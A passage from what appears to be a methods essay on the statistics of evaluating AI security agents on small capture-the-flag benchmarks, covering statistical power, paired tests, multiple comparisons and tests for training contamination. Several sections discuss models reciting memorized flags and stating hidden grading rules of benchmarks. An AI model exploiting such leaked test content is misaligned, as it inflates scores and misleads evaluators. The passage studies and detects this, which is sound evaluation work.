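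When agents solve nearly all of a benchmark's tasks, their results can differ on only a few. *CT0* (2026), which presents a small language model for security, reports that the strongest models solve more than 80% of 33 Cybench challenges within three attempts. If an agent solves 27 of the 33, only a perfect score could be significantly better on the exact test. If it solves 28, even a perfect score would not be significantly better.

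*CT0* therefore switched to the 171 subtasks that make up Cybench's 40 tasks. The new model solved 21.1% of them, compared with 7.6% for the model it was built on. Subtasks avoid the ceiling, but results from the same task are clustered. A paired test should therefore average each model's subtask results within each task and use the 40 differences between the models.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) argues that ordinary statistical standards apply to hard tasks once agents solve some of them. Some testers may feel that hard tasks need less statistical care because an agent can't solve them by guessing. Wang accepts this in the extreme case, since nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem. But a test that hard would nearly always end in failure and provide no information.

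### Averages over many runs

With several runs per task, the tester can compare success rates instead of single results. Suppose A's chance of solving a task exceeds B's by an amount that varies from task to task, with a standard deviation of ω. If each agent attempts n tasks T times, the variance decomposition from earlier gives:

Var(mean difference) = (ω² + σ_A²/T + σ_B²/T) / n

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the two agents' within-task variances. An observed difference is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of results to be significant, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold. The minimum detectable effect is therefore 2.80 standard errors, which approaches 2.80 × ω/√n as the number of runs grows. With ω = 0.25 and 40 tasks, that limit is 11 points.

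The following table assumes that both agents have the variances of the 90%-or-10% agent, 0.16 between tasks and 0.09 within them. An ω of 0.25 then corresponds to a correlation of 0.8 between the two agents' success rates.

| Runs per task, each agent | Detectable gap, separate sets of 40 tasks | Detectable gap, same 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 points | 22 points |
| 2 | 28 points | 17 points |
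| 5 | 26 points | 14 points |
| 10 | 26 points | 13 points |
| No limit | 25 points | 11 points |

Repeated runs help much more in the paired comparison. Pairing removes most of the variance between tasks, so random variation between runs of the same task makes up a larger share of what remains. But with 40 tasks, more runs can't bring the smallest detectable difference below 11 points. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 196 tasks, even with unlimited runs. Only a tester who cares just about these 40 tasks can leave out ω and detect smaller differences by adding runs.

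Wang measured these quantities for more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks. With one run per question, the standard error of a paired difference was usually about the same as that of a single model's score. For a score of 50% on 40 tasks, that standard error is 7.9 points, which again gives a minimum detectable effect of 22 points. Run-to-run noise was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions, but it was smaller on one coding benchmark at a low temperature.

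On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant gap for a model that scores 50% is 11 points without pairing or repeated runs. Either technique alone reduces it to 8 points, and both together reduce it to between 2 and 4. The techniques may help less with security agents, which may differ more in what they can do than the models in this comparison.

### Agents that are good at different tasks

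Pairing helps only to the extent that the same tasks are hard for both agents. Two versions of one agent might have an ω of 0.1, and 40 tasks with many runs could then detect a gap as small as 4.4 points. The previous section described two agents that match on 32 of 40 tasks, while each does far better than the other on four of the remaining eight. Their ω is 0.36, so the smallest detectable gap is 16 points. If the agents' strengths were unrelated, pairing would not help, and the smallest detectable gap would be 25 points.

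In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-V3-0324 attempted 658 capture-the-flag challenges. Both solved 181 of them, Qwen alone solved 44, and DeepSeek alone solved 49. Their totals were almost equal, at 225 and 230, but about a third of the challenges that at least one model solved were solved by only one. In a 40-task benchmark drawn from those challenges, about 14 tasks would be solved by only one model. For the difference to be significant, the better model would have to solve at least 12 of those 14, which is a gap of 25 percentage points between the two models' scores.

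Some of the disagreements are probably due to luck, though the paper treats them as evidence of complementary strengths. Many challenges were solved only once in 12 attempts, and the other model could easily have been the one to solve them. Repeating the runs would show how many of the disagreements persist.

An agent's strengths can also vary by task category. On the small benchmark in *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (2025), Qwen 3 ranked in the middle overall but matched Claude 4 Sonnet's perfect score on web tasks. A benchmark with more web tasks would have made Qwen look relatively better. For the same reason, pairing can't fully correct for taking tasks from a single competition. It cancels the competition's general difficulty, but not the advantage an agent gets if the puzzle style suits it.

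### Why significant results exaggerate

Weak tests often miss real differences and tend to overestimate the ones they find. With 40 tasks and one run each, a gap must be at least 15 points to be statistically significant under the exact test. If A's true advantage is 5 points, every significant result in A's favor therefore overstates that advantage at least threefold.

In a more typical case, one agent has a true advantage of 10 percentage points: 15% of tasks are solved only by that agent and 5% only by its rival. The exact test then has only 17% power, and the significant results show an average gap of 20 points, twice the true one. A tester who repeats the comparison after a significant result should expect a smaller gap, even if the agents have not changed.

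Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, examined whether popular language tests were large enough to detect the improvements that papers claimed. One test in the GLUE collection, with 147 items, could reliably detect only improvements of about 5.3 points or more over the best model, while papers claimed an average improvement of 1.7. Another, with 1,725 items, could detect improvements of 1.6 points or more, but the average claim was 0.6. The researchers estimated that only 46% of the comparisons they surveyed had adequate power.

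Card and colleagues also give an example that uses McNemar's test to compare two models on 500 items. The new model is truly 2 points better, and the two models agree on 90% of the items. Power is about 25%, and significant results overstate the improvement by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, power rises to nearly 80% and the overstatement falls to a factor of 1.1. When power is very low, a significant result can even favor the worse model. Card and colleagues recommend estimating power before running a test, because power calculated afterward from the observed difference only restates the p-value.

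### Comparing many agents at once

Testing many pairs of agents creates more chances for a false alarm. Cybench's first results covered eight models, which make 28 pairs. If all eight were equally good and each test had a false alarm rate of 5%, a tester would expect 1.4 false alarms. The chance of at least one would be about 50%, lower than the 76% for independent pairs, because each model appears in seven pairs.

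Holm's method, a common correction, sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 5% divided by the number of tests, which is 0.0018 for 28 tests. The next smallest has to be below 5%/27, and so on until one fails. For 28 exact tests on 40 tasks, the first significant result would require a split of at least 11 to 0, a gap of 27.5 percentage points.

The differences Zhang and colleagues found are far smaller than that. The best model solved only five more tasks than the weakest. That gap is too small to be significant in the exact test, even without a correction, so these scores alone don't establish that any of the eight models was better than any other. They also found that running commands in a pseudoterminal or adding web search helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet but hurt GPT-4o. That claim is harder to establish than either change alone, because it compares two differences. If both are equally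 noisy and independent, the standard error of the comparison is 1.4 times that of either difference.

Even on very large benchmarks, apparent differences can stop being significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Chandrahas compared nine models' published scores on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant. These gaps ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 points, and each would have been significant by the ordinary formula if tested alone. Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test because results for individual questions weren't public. A paired test might have separated more of the models.

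A tester with a small benchmark can avoid most of this loss of power by naming one important comparison in advance, such as the new model against its predecessor. Correcting for 28 pairs makes sense only if the tester wants to rank all eight models.

### How many runs do published margins need?

*The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to agent evolution, which improves agents automatically. A language model writes new prompts, stored advice or scaffold code for an agent, tests the result, and usually keeps the versions that score higher. The paper collects 171 results from nine papers on these methods. The median margin over the strongest competitor was 3.4 points, and the middle half of the margins ranged from 1.2 to 6.6. None of the results had an error bar.

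The researchers then ran seven methods many times to measure how much their scores varied. From this they calculated how many independent runs of each method would detect a given true margin with 80% power:

| Benchmark | 1.2 points | 3.4 points | 6.6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench (spreadsheet editing) | 33 | 5 | 2 |
| OfficeQA (questions about documents) | 75 | 10 | 3 |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 152 | 19 | 6 |
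| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 181 | 23 | 6 |

Detecting the smallest margin takes 33 to 181 runs per method, and detecting the largest takes 2 to 6. On Terminal-Bench, a single run of each of four methods identified the best one only 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess.

Zeng and colleagues restarted the whole improvement process for each run in this table, whereas runs elsewhere in this section retest the same finished agent. Each of their runs therefore produced a new agent, which could be better or worse than the last. Testing each of these agents many times would remove the test noise but not the differences between agents. For a 3.4-point margin, that would reduce the number of runs needed from 23 to about 3 on Terminal-Bench, but only from 19 to about 9 on ALFWorld, because the agents differed more there.

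The study also found exaggerated gains in 16 runs of two methods on Terminal-Bench. The scores used to choose between versions rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points. When the researchers retested the chosen versions on the same tasks, the changes ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2, so the methods had mostly selected lucky results. A security team that tries many scaffolds and keeps the best scorer should expect the same problem and rerun that scaffold before reporting its score.

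These run counts apply to fixed test sets, such as the 53 Terminal-Bench tasks held back for testing, so they do not account for uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

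## Can comparing older and newer tasks reveal contamination?

A model's training cutoff is the date at which most of its training data ends. The usual test for training contamination compares the model's success rate on tasks published before that date with its rate on tasks published after it. If the model does much worse on the newer tasks, memory may have helped it with the older ones. Outsiders like this test because companies rarely disclose their training data, and the only dates they need are the model's cutoff and the tasks' publication dates.

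Zhang and colleagues mention in the Cybench paper that Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 finals of a student-run competition at New York University but scored no points on the 2023 finals, which came after its training cutoff. The drop suggests contamination, but it could also have occurred because the 2023 finals were harder.

Comparing one agent's scores on older and newer tasks does not cancel out task difficulty, unlike the previous section's comparison of two agents on the same tasks. *ConStat* (2024), which presents a statistical test for contamination, warns that even a slightly harder comparison set would make a clean benchmark look contaminated.

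### What could the test detect on Cybench?

Zhang and colleagues put the training cutoff of seven of their eight models at December 2023. Of Cybench's 40 tasks, 23 came out before then and 17 afterward. If n₁ older and n₂ newer tasks are independent draws, and the agent attempts each one T times, the difference between its two average scores has a standard error of:

SE = √( (σ_b² + σ_w²/T) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

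The agent in earlier examples has a between-task variance of 0.16, which is a standard deviation of 40 points, and a within-task variance of 0.09. With one run per task, the standard error of the difference between older and newer tasks is 0.5 × √(1/23 + 1/17), or 16 points. The minimum detectable effect is 2.80 times that, or 45 points. Ten runs per task reduce it to 37 points, and unlimited runs would reduce it to 36.

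Few plausible cases of contamination are that large. Suppose the model has memorized the solutions to five of the 23 older tasks and would otherwise have failed them. This inflates its score on the older tasks by 22 points, but with one run per task the test would detect it only about a quarter of the time. Reliably detecting a 10-point inflation would require about 250 tasks in each group, even with unlimited runs.

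The test has somewhat more power when scores are near 100%, because they vary less there. If a model solved every older task, Fisher's exact test would detect a drop to a true success rate of 70% on newer tasks about 80% of the time, but would detect a drop to 85% only 24% of the time.

These figures assume that the competition a task comes from doesn't affect agents' success rates. All 17 of the later tasks come from one HackTheBox event, and none of the earlier tasks do, so the effect of publication date can't be separated from the effect of the competition. If tasks from the same competition have a correlation of 0.05, as in the earlier table, agents' success rates vary between competitions with a standard deviation of about 11 points. The minimum detectable effect with one run per task then rises from 45 points to 58. Adding more tasks from the same four competitions could not reduce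 it below about 36 points.

GPT-4o did better on the newer tasks, the opposite of what contamination would produce. Without hints, it solved five tasks, all released after its training cutoff according to Zhang and colleagues. With the December 2023 dividing line, it solved 5 of 17 newer tasks and 0 of 23 older ones (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.009). Seeing the older tasks in training is unlikely to have made the model worse at them. The likely explanation is that HackTheBox supplied most of the easy tasks. Testers should also consider differences in difficulty when the older tasks have the higher score.

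Adjusting for first-solve time, the time the fastest human team took, could remove some of the difference in difficulty. But the HackTheBox event drew far more teams than the others, and the first solution to a given puzzle tends to come sooner when more teams compete. A HackTheBox task with a first-solve time of ten minutes is therefore probably harder than a Glacier task with the same time. After the adjustment, agents would seem to do worse than expected on the newer tasks, which would look like contamination of the older ones.

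The test is impossible for any model with a cutoff after March 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Cybench has no newer tasks.

### A natural experiment with programming problems

The best-known comparison of this kind had far more data. In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) treated the September 2021 training cutoff of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as a natural experiment. Codeforces, a programming contest site, supplied 6,738 problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it. Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing code, supplied 765 from before and 72 from after.

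Their main test didn't simply compare average scores. For each problem, they counted how often its name or number appeared in public code on GitHub, as a rough measure of how much text about it a model could have seen. They then fitted this regression:

success ~ (difficulty + GitHub presence) × released after cutoff

Popular problems might be easier than obscure ones, in which case GitHub presence would predict success both before and after the cutoff. If it predicts success only before the cutoff, memorization is a more natural explanation. This design still works if overall difficulty changes between the two periods, because it compares popular problems with obscure ones within each period.

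For Codeforces problems released before the training cutoff, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of a problem's GitHub presence multiplied the odds that GPT-4's program passed a test case by 1.045. For problems released after the cutoff, the multiplier was 1.000. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the multipliers were 1.025 before the cutoff and 1.014 after it. Roberts and colleagues interpret this pattern as strong evidence that both models had seen the older problems.

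The evidence of contamination is stronger for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The effects before and after the cutoff have to differ from each other. An effect that is significant only before the cutoff isn't enough, because the later estimate was based on fewer problems and was less precise. Judging by the published intervals, GPT-4's two effects differ by 5.7 standard errors, but GPT-3.5-Turbo's differ by only 1.3.

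Even GPT-4's result is less certain than it looks. The regression counts each test case as a separate trial, and some problems have more than 500 test cases. Test cases for the same problem tend to pass or fail together because they all run the same program. If accounting for this tripled the standard errors, GPT-4's two effects would no longer differ significantly. The researchers also counted GitHub mentions of 2023 problems only months after those problems appeared, so the counts are a noisier measure of popularity. That would weaken their link with success even without contamination.

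The problems also changed over time. The median input in Codeforces' public test cases grew from 18 characters before the cutoff to 38 after it. On Project Euler, neither model solved any of the newer problems, so the regression couldn't produce any estimates for that period. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out unknown factors that affect both exposure and performance.

Small samples can still reveal extreme contamination. In March 2023, Horace He reported, in a post that Roberts and colleagues cite, that GPT-4 had solved all ten Codeforces problems he chose from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Twenty problems were enough to give a p-value of about 0.00001 because the gap was the largest possible. Both sets came from the easiest level, which removed much of the difference in difficulty.

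### Live contests against an older public set

Security researchers can get new tasks by entering agents in live competitions, before anyone has published solutions. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, built a system for this and used it in five contests in July and August 2025. For comparison, they ran the same agents on 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, which come from the 2017 to 2023 editions of New York University's competition. The agents had up to three attempts at each challenge, with a limit of about $3 per attempt.

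| Model | Scaffold | Live contests | Older public set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 5.1% | 14.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 5.1% | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 5.1% | 10.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 6.8% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 5.7% | 12.8% |

The average was 14.4% on the older set and 6.3% in the live contests. Lee and colleagues give only point estimates, because nobody can rerun a live contest often enough to measure the variation. The percentages still allow a rough estimate of the uncertainty. They imply 176 live challenges. If all the challenges were independent, the standard error of the 8.2-point gap would be at most 3.2 points, putting the gap at least 2.6 standard errors from zero. But the live challenges came from only five contests. With a correlation of 0.05 between challenges in the same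 contest, the standard error could be about 4.5 points, and the gap would no longer be significant.

Even if the gap is real, its cause is unclear. Lee and colleagues compared difficulty using the weights that CTFtime, a site that tracks competitions, gives each event. The live contests averaged 39.64 and the older ones 31.64, and they call the two groups broadly comparable. But the higher average suggests that the live contests were harder, which would explain part of the gap without contamination. The weights are also a poor guide to individual tasks because they describe whole events and depend partly on community votes. Zhang and colleagues rate the New York University challenges as university-level and SekaiCTF, one of the five live contests, as professional-level. In SekaiCTF, five of the six combinations of model and scaffold finished without a rank, presumably because they solved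 nothing.

Comparing the three models doesn't help separate contamination from harder live contests as explanations for the better results on the older set. All three had cutoffs after the entire older set was public and before the live contests began, so they were all exposed to the same tasks. Each did 2.2 to 2.4 times as well on the older set as on the live contests. Either harder live contests or contamination that helped all three about equally would produce that pattern.

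Lee and colleagues also tried to hold difficulty constant by rerunning two of the models on the older set with an added instruction not to use pre-trained knowledge or direct information about the challenge. Successes fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. Because the tasks were the same, their difficulty can't explain the drop. However, an agent that follows this instruction may also stop using ordinary knowledge of hacking, so the drop doesn't measure contamination alone. Lee and colleagues rightly describe their overall evidence as suggestive and say that difficulty and contamination are very hard to separate. Scores from live contests are still valuable because memorized solutions can't have inflated them, even if it's unclear why they differ from scores on the older set.

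### What could PentestEval have missed?

A test that finds no drop needs the same scrutiny. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on the stages of penetration testing, in which security experts attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses. The benchmark has 346 tasks in 12 simulated scenarios. For each model, the paper compared tasks whose vulnerabilities were public before the model's cutoff with the remaining tasks. It found no consistent advantage for the older group across stages and concluded that exposure to public information about vulnerabilities had a limited effect.

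"No consistent advantage" is true only across stages. Within several stages, the gaps are large and nearly all in the same direction:

| Stage | Models that did better on the older group | Average gap, older minus newer |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering possible weaknesses | 9 of 9 | +0.20 |
| Filtering out those that don't apply | 7 of 9 | +0.09 |
| Deciding what to attack | 7 of 9 | +0.14 |
| Writing an exploit that works | 0 of 9 | −0.49 |
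| Repairing a faulty exploit | 1 of 9 | −0.21 |

Scores have a maximum of 1. Averaging a gap of +0.20 with one of −0.49 doesn't show that either is due to chance. The two groups probably contain different kinds of tasks. The newer group includes 83 weaknesses with no entry in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities, and for recent models these make up most of the group. For Qwen-Plus, only 11 of the 94 weaknesses in the newer group are catalog entries that appeared after the model's cutoff. Yang and colleagues explain elsewhere in the paper that uncataloged weaknesses are harder to find through web searches. This could account for the gap in the first stage. Some uncataloged weaknesses, such as weak passwords, may also be easier to exploit.

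The study doesn't report how many tasks fell into each group, but its published success rates for exploit repair match a split of 16 older and 20 newer cases for six of the models, 12 and 24 for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-Mini, and 3 and 33 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. At the average success rate of about 60%, with 16 and 20 independent cases, the standard error of the gap is √(0.24 × (1/16 + 1/20)), or 16 points, so the minimum detectable effect is 46 points. For GPT-3.5-Turbo it is more than 80 points, but a model that succeeds on 60% of the newer cases can do at most 40 points better on the older ones.

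An inflation of 20 or 30 points could therefore easily have gone unnoticed in this stage, and differences in difficulty could have hidden an even larger one. Qwen-Plus repaired 6 of the 16 older exploits and 17 of the 20 newer ones. Contamination would raise the score on the older exploits, but that score was 48 points lower (p = 0.005). If the older exploits were that much harder to repair, memorization could have raised the model's score on them a lot and still left it below the score on the newer ones.

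The other stages probably aren't much better for this comparison, because all the tasks come from the same 12 scenarios. GPT-4o's scores for gathering weaknesses ranged from 0.02 in one scenario to 0.97 in another, with a standard deviation of 0.31. If six scenarios were entirely old and six entirely new, the minimum detectable effect would be about 0.5.

Yang and colleagues have a stronger argument for low contamination that doesn't rely on comparing older and newer tasks. They built their own environments and didn't publish the expert solutions before testing, so the models couldn't have seen the exact tasks and answers. Where a task required details of a vulnerability, every model received them. The models could still have benefited from reading about the same vulnerabilities in training.

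### Several models with different cutoffs

A better design gives the same tasks to several models with different cutoffs. Suppose agent A's training data ends a year before agent B's. Tasks published during that year could be in B's training data but not in A's, and tasks published later could be in neither. Imaginary results might look like this:

| | Published between the two cutoffs | Published after both |
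|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 40% | 30% |
| Agent B | 75% | 45% |
| B's lead | 35 points | 15 points |

B's score drops by 30 points from the older tasks to the newer ones, which is all the usual test would measure. A's score also drops, by 10 points, and neither group of tasks was in A's training data, so the newer tasks seem to be harder. B's lead over A shrinks from 35 points to 15, which suggests that contamination added about 20 points to B's score on the older tasks.

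Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) uses one to measure how much training on a piece of text improves a model's ability to predict it. The study used versions of the Pythia models, a public research series, saved at many points during training. Testers of commercial models rarely have access to such versions, so they have to compare different models.

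The design fits into the mixed-effects model from earlier, with contamination as a term that depends on both the agent and the task:

logit(p_ai) = μ + α_a + u_i + δc_ai + v_ai

Here c_ai is 1 if task i was public before agent a's cutoff, and 0 otherwise. The coefficient δ is the effect of contamination, in log-odds. Comparing agents on the same task cancels the task's difficulty, u_i, and then comparing an agent's lead on two groups of tasks cancels its general ability, α_a. This leaves δ and the average of the v_ai terms, which represent each agent's particular strengths and weaknesses.

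The regression can separate δ from difficulty only if some tasks are old for one agent and new for another. In the live-contest study, c_ai was 1 for every model on the older set and 0 for every model in the live contests. The data therefore can't distinguish δ from a difference in difficulty between the two sets, and adding more models or runs wouldn't change that.

The table below shows how much the stronger design improves power, using Cybench's group sizes of 23 and 17 and the same agent variances as before. It assumes that the true gap between two agents varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, and that each agent contributes half of this variance.

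| Runs per task | One model, older against newer tasks | Two models with different cutoffs | One exposed model against many unexposed ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 points | 44 points | 31 points |
| 5 | 38 points | 28 points | 20 points |
| 10 | 37 points | 25 points | 18 points |
| No limit | 36 points | 22 points | 16 points |

With one run per task, adding a second model hardly helps, because the random variation in its results adds about as much noise as the comparison removes by accounting for task difficulty. With ten runs per task, the minimum detectable effect falls by about a third. A large panel of unexposed models cuts it in half, provided that their strengths and weaknesses are unrelated. Even then, a 40-task benchmark can't reliably detect 10-point inflation.

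*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) made this kind of comparison outside security, testing models with different cutoffs on the same 208 questions, whose answers became known on particular dates. Models were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on questions that resolved before their cutoffs. When the study restricted the ranking to 94 questions that were uncontaminated for every model, Claude Opus fell from second place to ninth, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth. The paper concludes that contamination substantially changes the ranking. Some of that movement must be noise, since a ranking based on 94 questions would differ from one based on 208 even if no model had seen any answers.

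### What the stronger design still assumes

The main assumption is that B's lead over A would have been the same on both groups of tasks without contamination. This can fail in percentage points even when B's advantage is constant in log-odds. Suppose B's log-odds of success are 1 higher than A's on every task. If A solves 50% of the middle tasks and 10% of the newest ones, B solves 73% and 23%. Its lead shrinks from 23 points to 13, and a tester who works in percentage points would mistake the 10-point difference for contamination. Working in log-odds avoids the error here because the example assumes a constant gain in log-odds, which may not hold for real tasks.

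The lead can also change for reasons other than contamination. B's later training data may include new attack techniques and software, which would help it with tasks from that period even if it had never seen them. If the newest tasks all come from one competition, they may suit A's style better. The design cancels out a competition's general difficulty, but not any advantage it gives one agent over the other.

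A stated cutoff is also only approximate. Roberts and colleagues note that GPT-4's training included a small amount of data from after its official cutoff. A challenge may also become public months before anyone posts a good solution, so a model may not have been able to learn the answer until after the contest. Both errors put some tasks in the wrong group, which usually makes contamination look smaller than it is.

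For models trained since March 2024, Cybench has no tasks that came out after both cutoffs. A tester could compare a new model with one whose training data ended in December 2023, and check whether the new model's lead is larger on the 17 HackTheBox tasks than on the 23 that both models could have seen. This also assumes that contamination helped both models equally on the 23. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* found that larger Pythia models memorized more and retained it longer, so the assumption is doubtful. If contamination added 20 points to the new model's score on all 40 tasks and 10 points to the old model's score on the 23, the estimate would be 10 points, half the true effect.

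Old models can also be too weak for a useful comparison. GPT-4o solved none of the 23 earlier tasks without hints, so its results can't show which of them are easier for agents. The most useful pair would be two models of similar ability with different training cutoffs. Older models may also be withdrawn before a tester needs them. Lee and colleagues had to leave Claude 3.5 Sonnet out of their follow-up test for this reason.

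PentestEval has more suitable data, since its nine models have cutoffs from September 2021 to March 2025 and attempted the same tasks. Yang and colleagues analyzed each model separately, so a joint analysis could improve on theirs. For exploit repair, however, only 4 of the 36 cases fall between GPT-4o's cutoff and those of the later models, so a comparison that relies on them could detect only a very large effect.

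### Why finding no gap doesn't clear a benchmark

Suppose a model scores the same on Cybench's 23 older tasks and its 17 newer ones. With one run per task, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 31 points on either side of zero, so the result is compatible with both no contamination and an inflation of 30 points. To rule out an inflation of more than 10 points, the top of the interval has to be below 10. If there is no contamination and the two groups are equally hard, a study with about 250 tasks in each group and unlimited runs has an 80% chance of meeting that requirement. The two-model design in the table would need about 100 tasks in each group.

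A precise estimate of zero could still be wrong if the older tasks were harder, as the repair cases in PentestEval seem to have been. It could also be zero because contamination inflated scores equally on older and newer tasks. New competition puzzles often reuse old ideas, and a company may have tuned its model on similar tasks or chosen among versions of the model by their benchmark scores. *ConStat* therefore defines contamination as inflated performance that doesn't carry over to the real task, whatever the cause.

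Developers can search their own training data for the tasks, which tells them more than a publication date does. However, the tasks that appear in the data may still differ in difficulty from the others. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) notes that comparing clean and contaminated subsets after training shows a correlation, not a causal effect. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report, left out estimates for some benchmarks because the clean or contaminated group had too few examples. Where the report found many overlaps but no gain in performance, it says that contamination may not have helped on those benchmarks, or that the search may have needed to match longer stretches of text to identify the contaminated examples correctly.

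## Which other tests for contamination work with few tasks?

Comparing average scores takes many tasks because a model can pass or fail any single task for reasons unrelated to contamination. But one task is enough to suggest that a model saw the answer in training if it writes out the flag of a challenge whose files it has never been given, because that behavior has almost no other explanation.

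The strength of this evidence depends on how often a guess would succeed. A flag of ten random letters and digits has 36^10 possible values, far too many to guess. Real flags are easier to guess because organizers often write them as phrases that hint at the solution, but guesses still almost never work. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched its own test records and found that all 14 models it checked had tried to guess Cybench flags and none had succeeded. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) traced the origin of 1,056 flags that agents recovered on four benchmarks and found that only one was a lucky guess.

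When chance success is this rare, a small benchmark has plenty of power. If a model can recite the flags of just 5% of tasks, asking it for the flags of 40 tasks will produce at least one correct flag 87% of the time. But comparing Cybench's older and newer tasks could reliably detect inflation only if it was about 45 points or more.

### Asking for the flag

In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) used this test on 88 reverse-engineering challenges, in which the agent has to work out what a compiled program does. They took 27 from picoCTF, a high-school competition that also supplied InterCode's tasks, and 61 from the New York University (NYU) benchmark described earlier. They gave each model only the challenge's description, without the program or any tools, and asked for the flag.

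| Model | Exact flags, picoCTF | Partial matches, picoCTF |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.4% (2 of 27) | 25.9% (7 of 27) |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 25.9% (7 of 27) |
| Codex | 0 | 18.5% (5 of 27) |

On the NYU challenges, no model produced an exact flag, and partial matches never exceeded 3.3%, or 2 of 61.

Opus's two exact flags are strong evidence of memory. Even if each guess had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance of two or more hits in 27 tasks would be about 1 in 2,900. The share of picoCTF flags that Opus can recite is much less certain, with a Clopper-Pearson interval of 1% to 24%. Finding no exact matches on the 61 NYU challenges does not rule out memory, since a model that could recite up to 5.9% of such flags might still score zero.

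The partial matches are much harder to interpret. Benkraouda and colleagues counted any answer that shared at least four consecutive characters with the real flag. Only about one in 6,500 pairs of random 20-character strings of lowercase letters, digits and underscores would share such a run, but flags aren't random. A model that reads a description about passwords and invents a flag containing "pass" could match four characters without having seen the challenge.

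The test therefore needs a chance baseline, which the paper doesn't provide. A tester could compare each answer with the flags of other challenges to see how often common words and spellings match. New challenges in the same style would give a better baseline, because it would also include lucky guesses based on the description. The NYU challenges are only a rough substitute. picoCTF's seven matches in 27 are significantly more than NYU's two in 61 (p = 0.003), but picoCTF's flags may be easier to guess from their descriptions.

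An earlier check on InterCode shows why it matters that the models had no files or tools. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) built an agent that solved 81 of 85 InterCode tasks, far above previous results, and they suspected contamination. They told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, and allowed it 12 turns. It got nine right, seven of them within one or two turns, but the researchers thought those seven tasks might just be straightforward. An agent that can still work on a task may solve an easy one despite the instruction, so the nine correct flags could reflect memory, skill or both. The researchers concluded that the experiment hadn't settled whether there was contamination.

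One of their ordinary runs is more suspicious. The agent used a web address that belonged to a different task and returned that task's flag. If the address wasn't in its instructions, the agent probably recalled it from memory. But the flag was wrong for the assigned task, so memory didn't raise the score in this run.

Tasks without flags can have other secrets, such as hidden grading rules. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined whether models state rules that appear only in the hidden tests of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench. In ordinary attempts, Kimi K3.1 Pro did so on 9 of 63 tasks and the older Kimi K3 on 1 of 63 (p = 0.02). When prompted to list their instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro did so on 34 of 66 tasks and Kimi K3 on 6 of 66. Models can guess some hidden rules, and the automatic judge that compared the rules can make mistakes, so the older model's results serve as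 a baseline for these effects. If Kimi K3 had also seen some of the tests, that baseline is too high and the comparison understates how much Kimi K3.1 Pro memorized.

### Altered copies of the same task

Testers can also change a task in ways that shouldn't affect a model that can really solve it. If the model does much worse on the altered version, its original success may have depended on recognizing the task. Each task serves as its own control, so the paired calculation from earlier applies. With 40 tasks, ten runs of each version and an effect that varies between tasks by 25 points, a tester could detect an average drop of about 13 points.

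Benkraouda and colleagues renamed challenges or reworded their descriptions, and left the programs unchanged. For each model, they used only challenges that it had solved in its first attempt. The table shows the share it solved again after each change:

| Model | picoCTF, renamed | picoCTF, reworded | NYU, renamed | NYU, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 100% | 92% | 92% |
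| Codex | 95% | 95% | 81% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 95% | 70% | 75% |

They conclude that models rely partly on surface cues but that most successes reflect real analysis. The drops may overstate this reliance, because the study made a single attempt at each altered challenge and didn't rerun the originals. Tasks chosen because a model solved them once include some lucky successes. If a tester keeps only the tasks that the 90%-or-10% agent from earlier sections solved in one attempt and reruns them unchanged, the agent will solve about 82% of them. GPT-5's 70% matches 14 of 20, and an agent with an 82% rerun rate would solve 14 or fewer about one time in seven.

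The pattern across the two sources also fits run-to-run variation better than memorization. The drops were largest on the NYU challenges, where models recalled almost nothing, and smallest on picoCTF, where Opus had reproduced whole flags. Models probably solve the easier picoCTF challenges more consistently. A better test would run both versions of every task several times, including the tasks the model failed at first.

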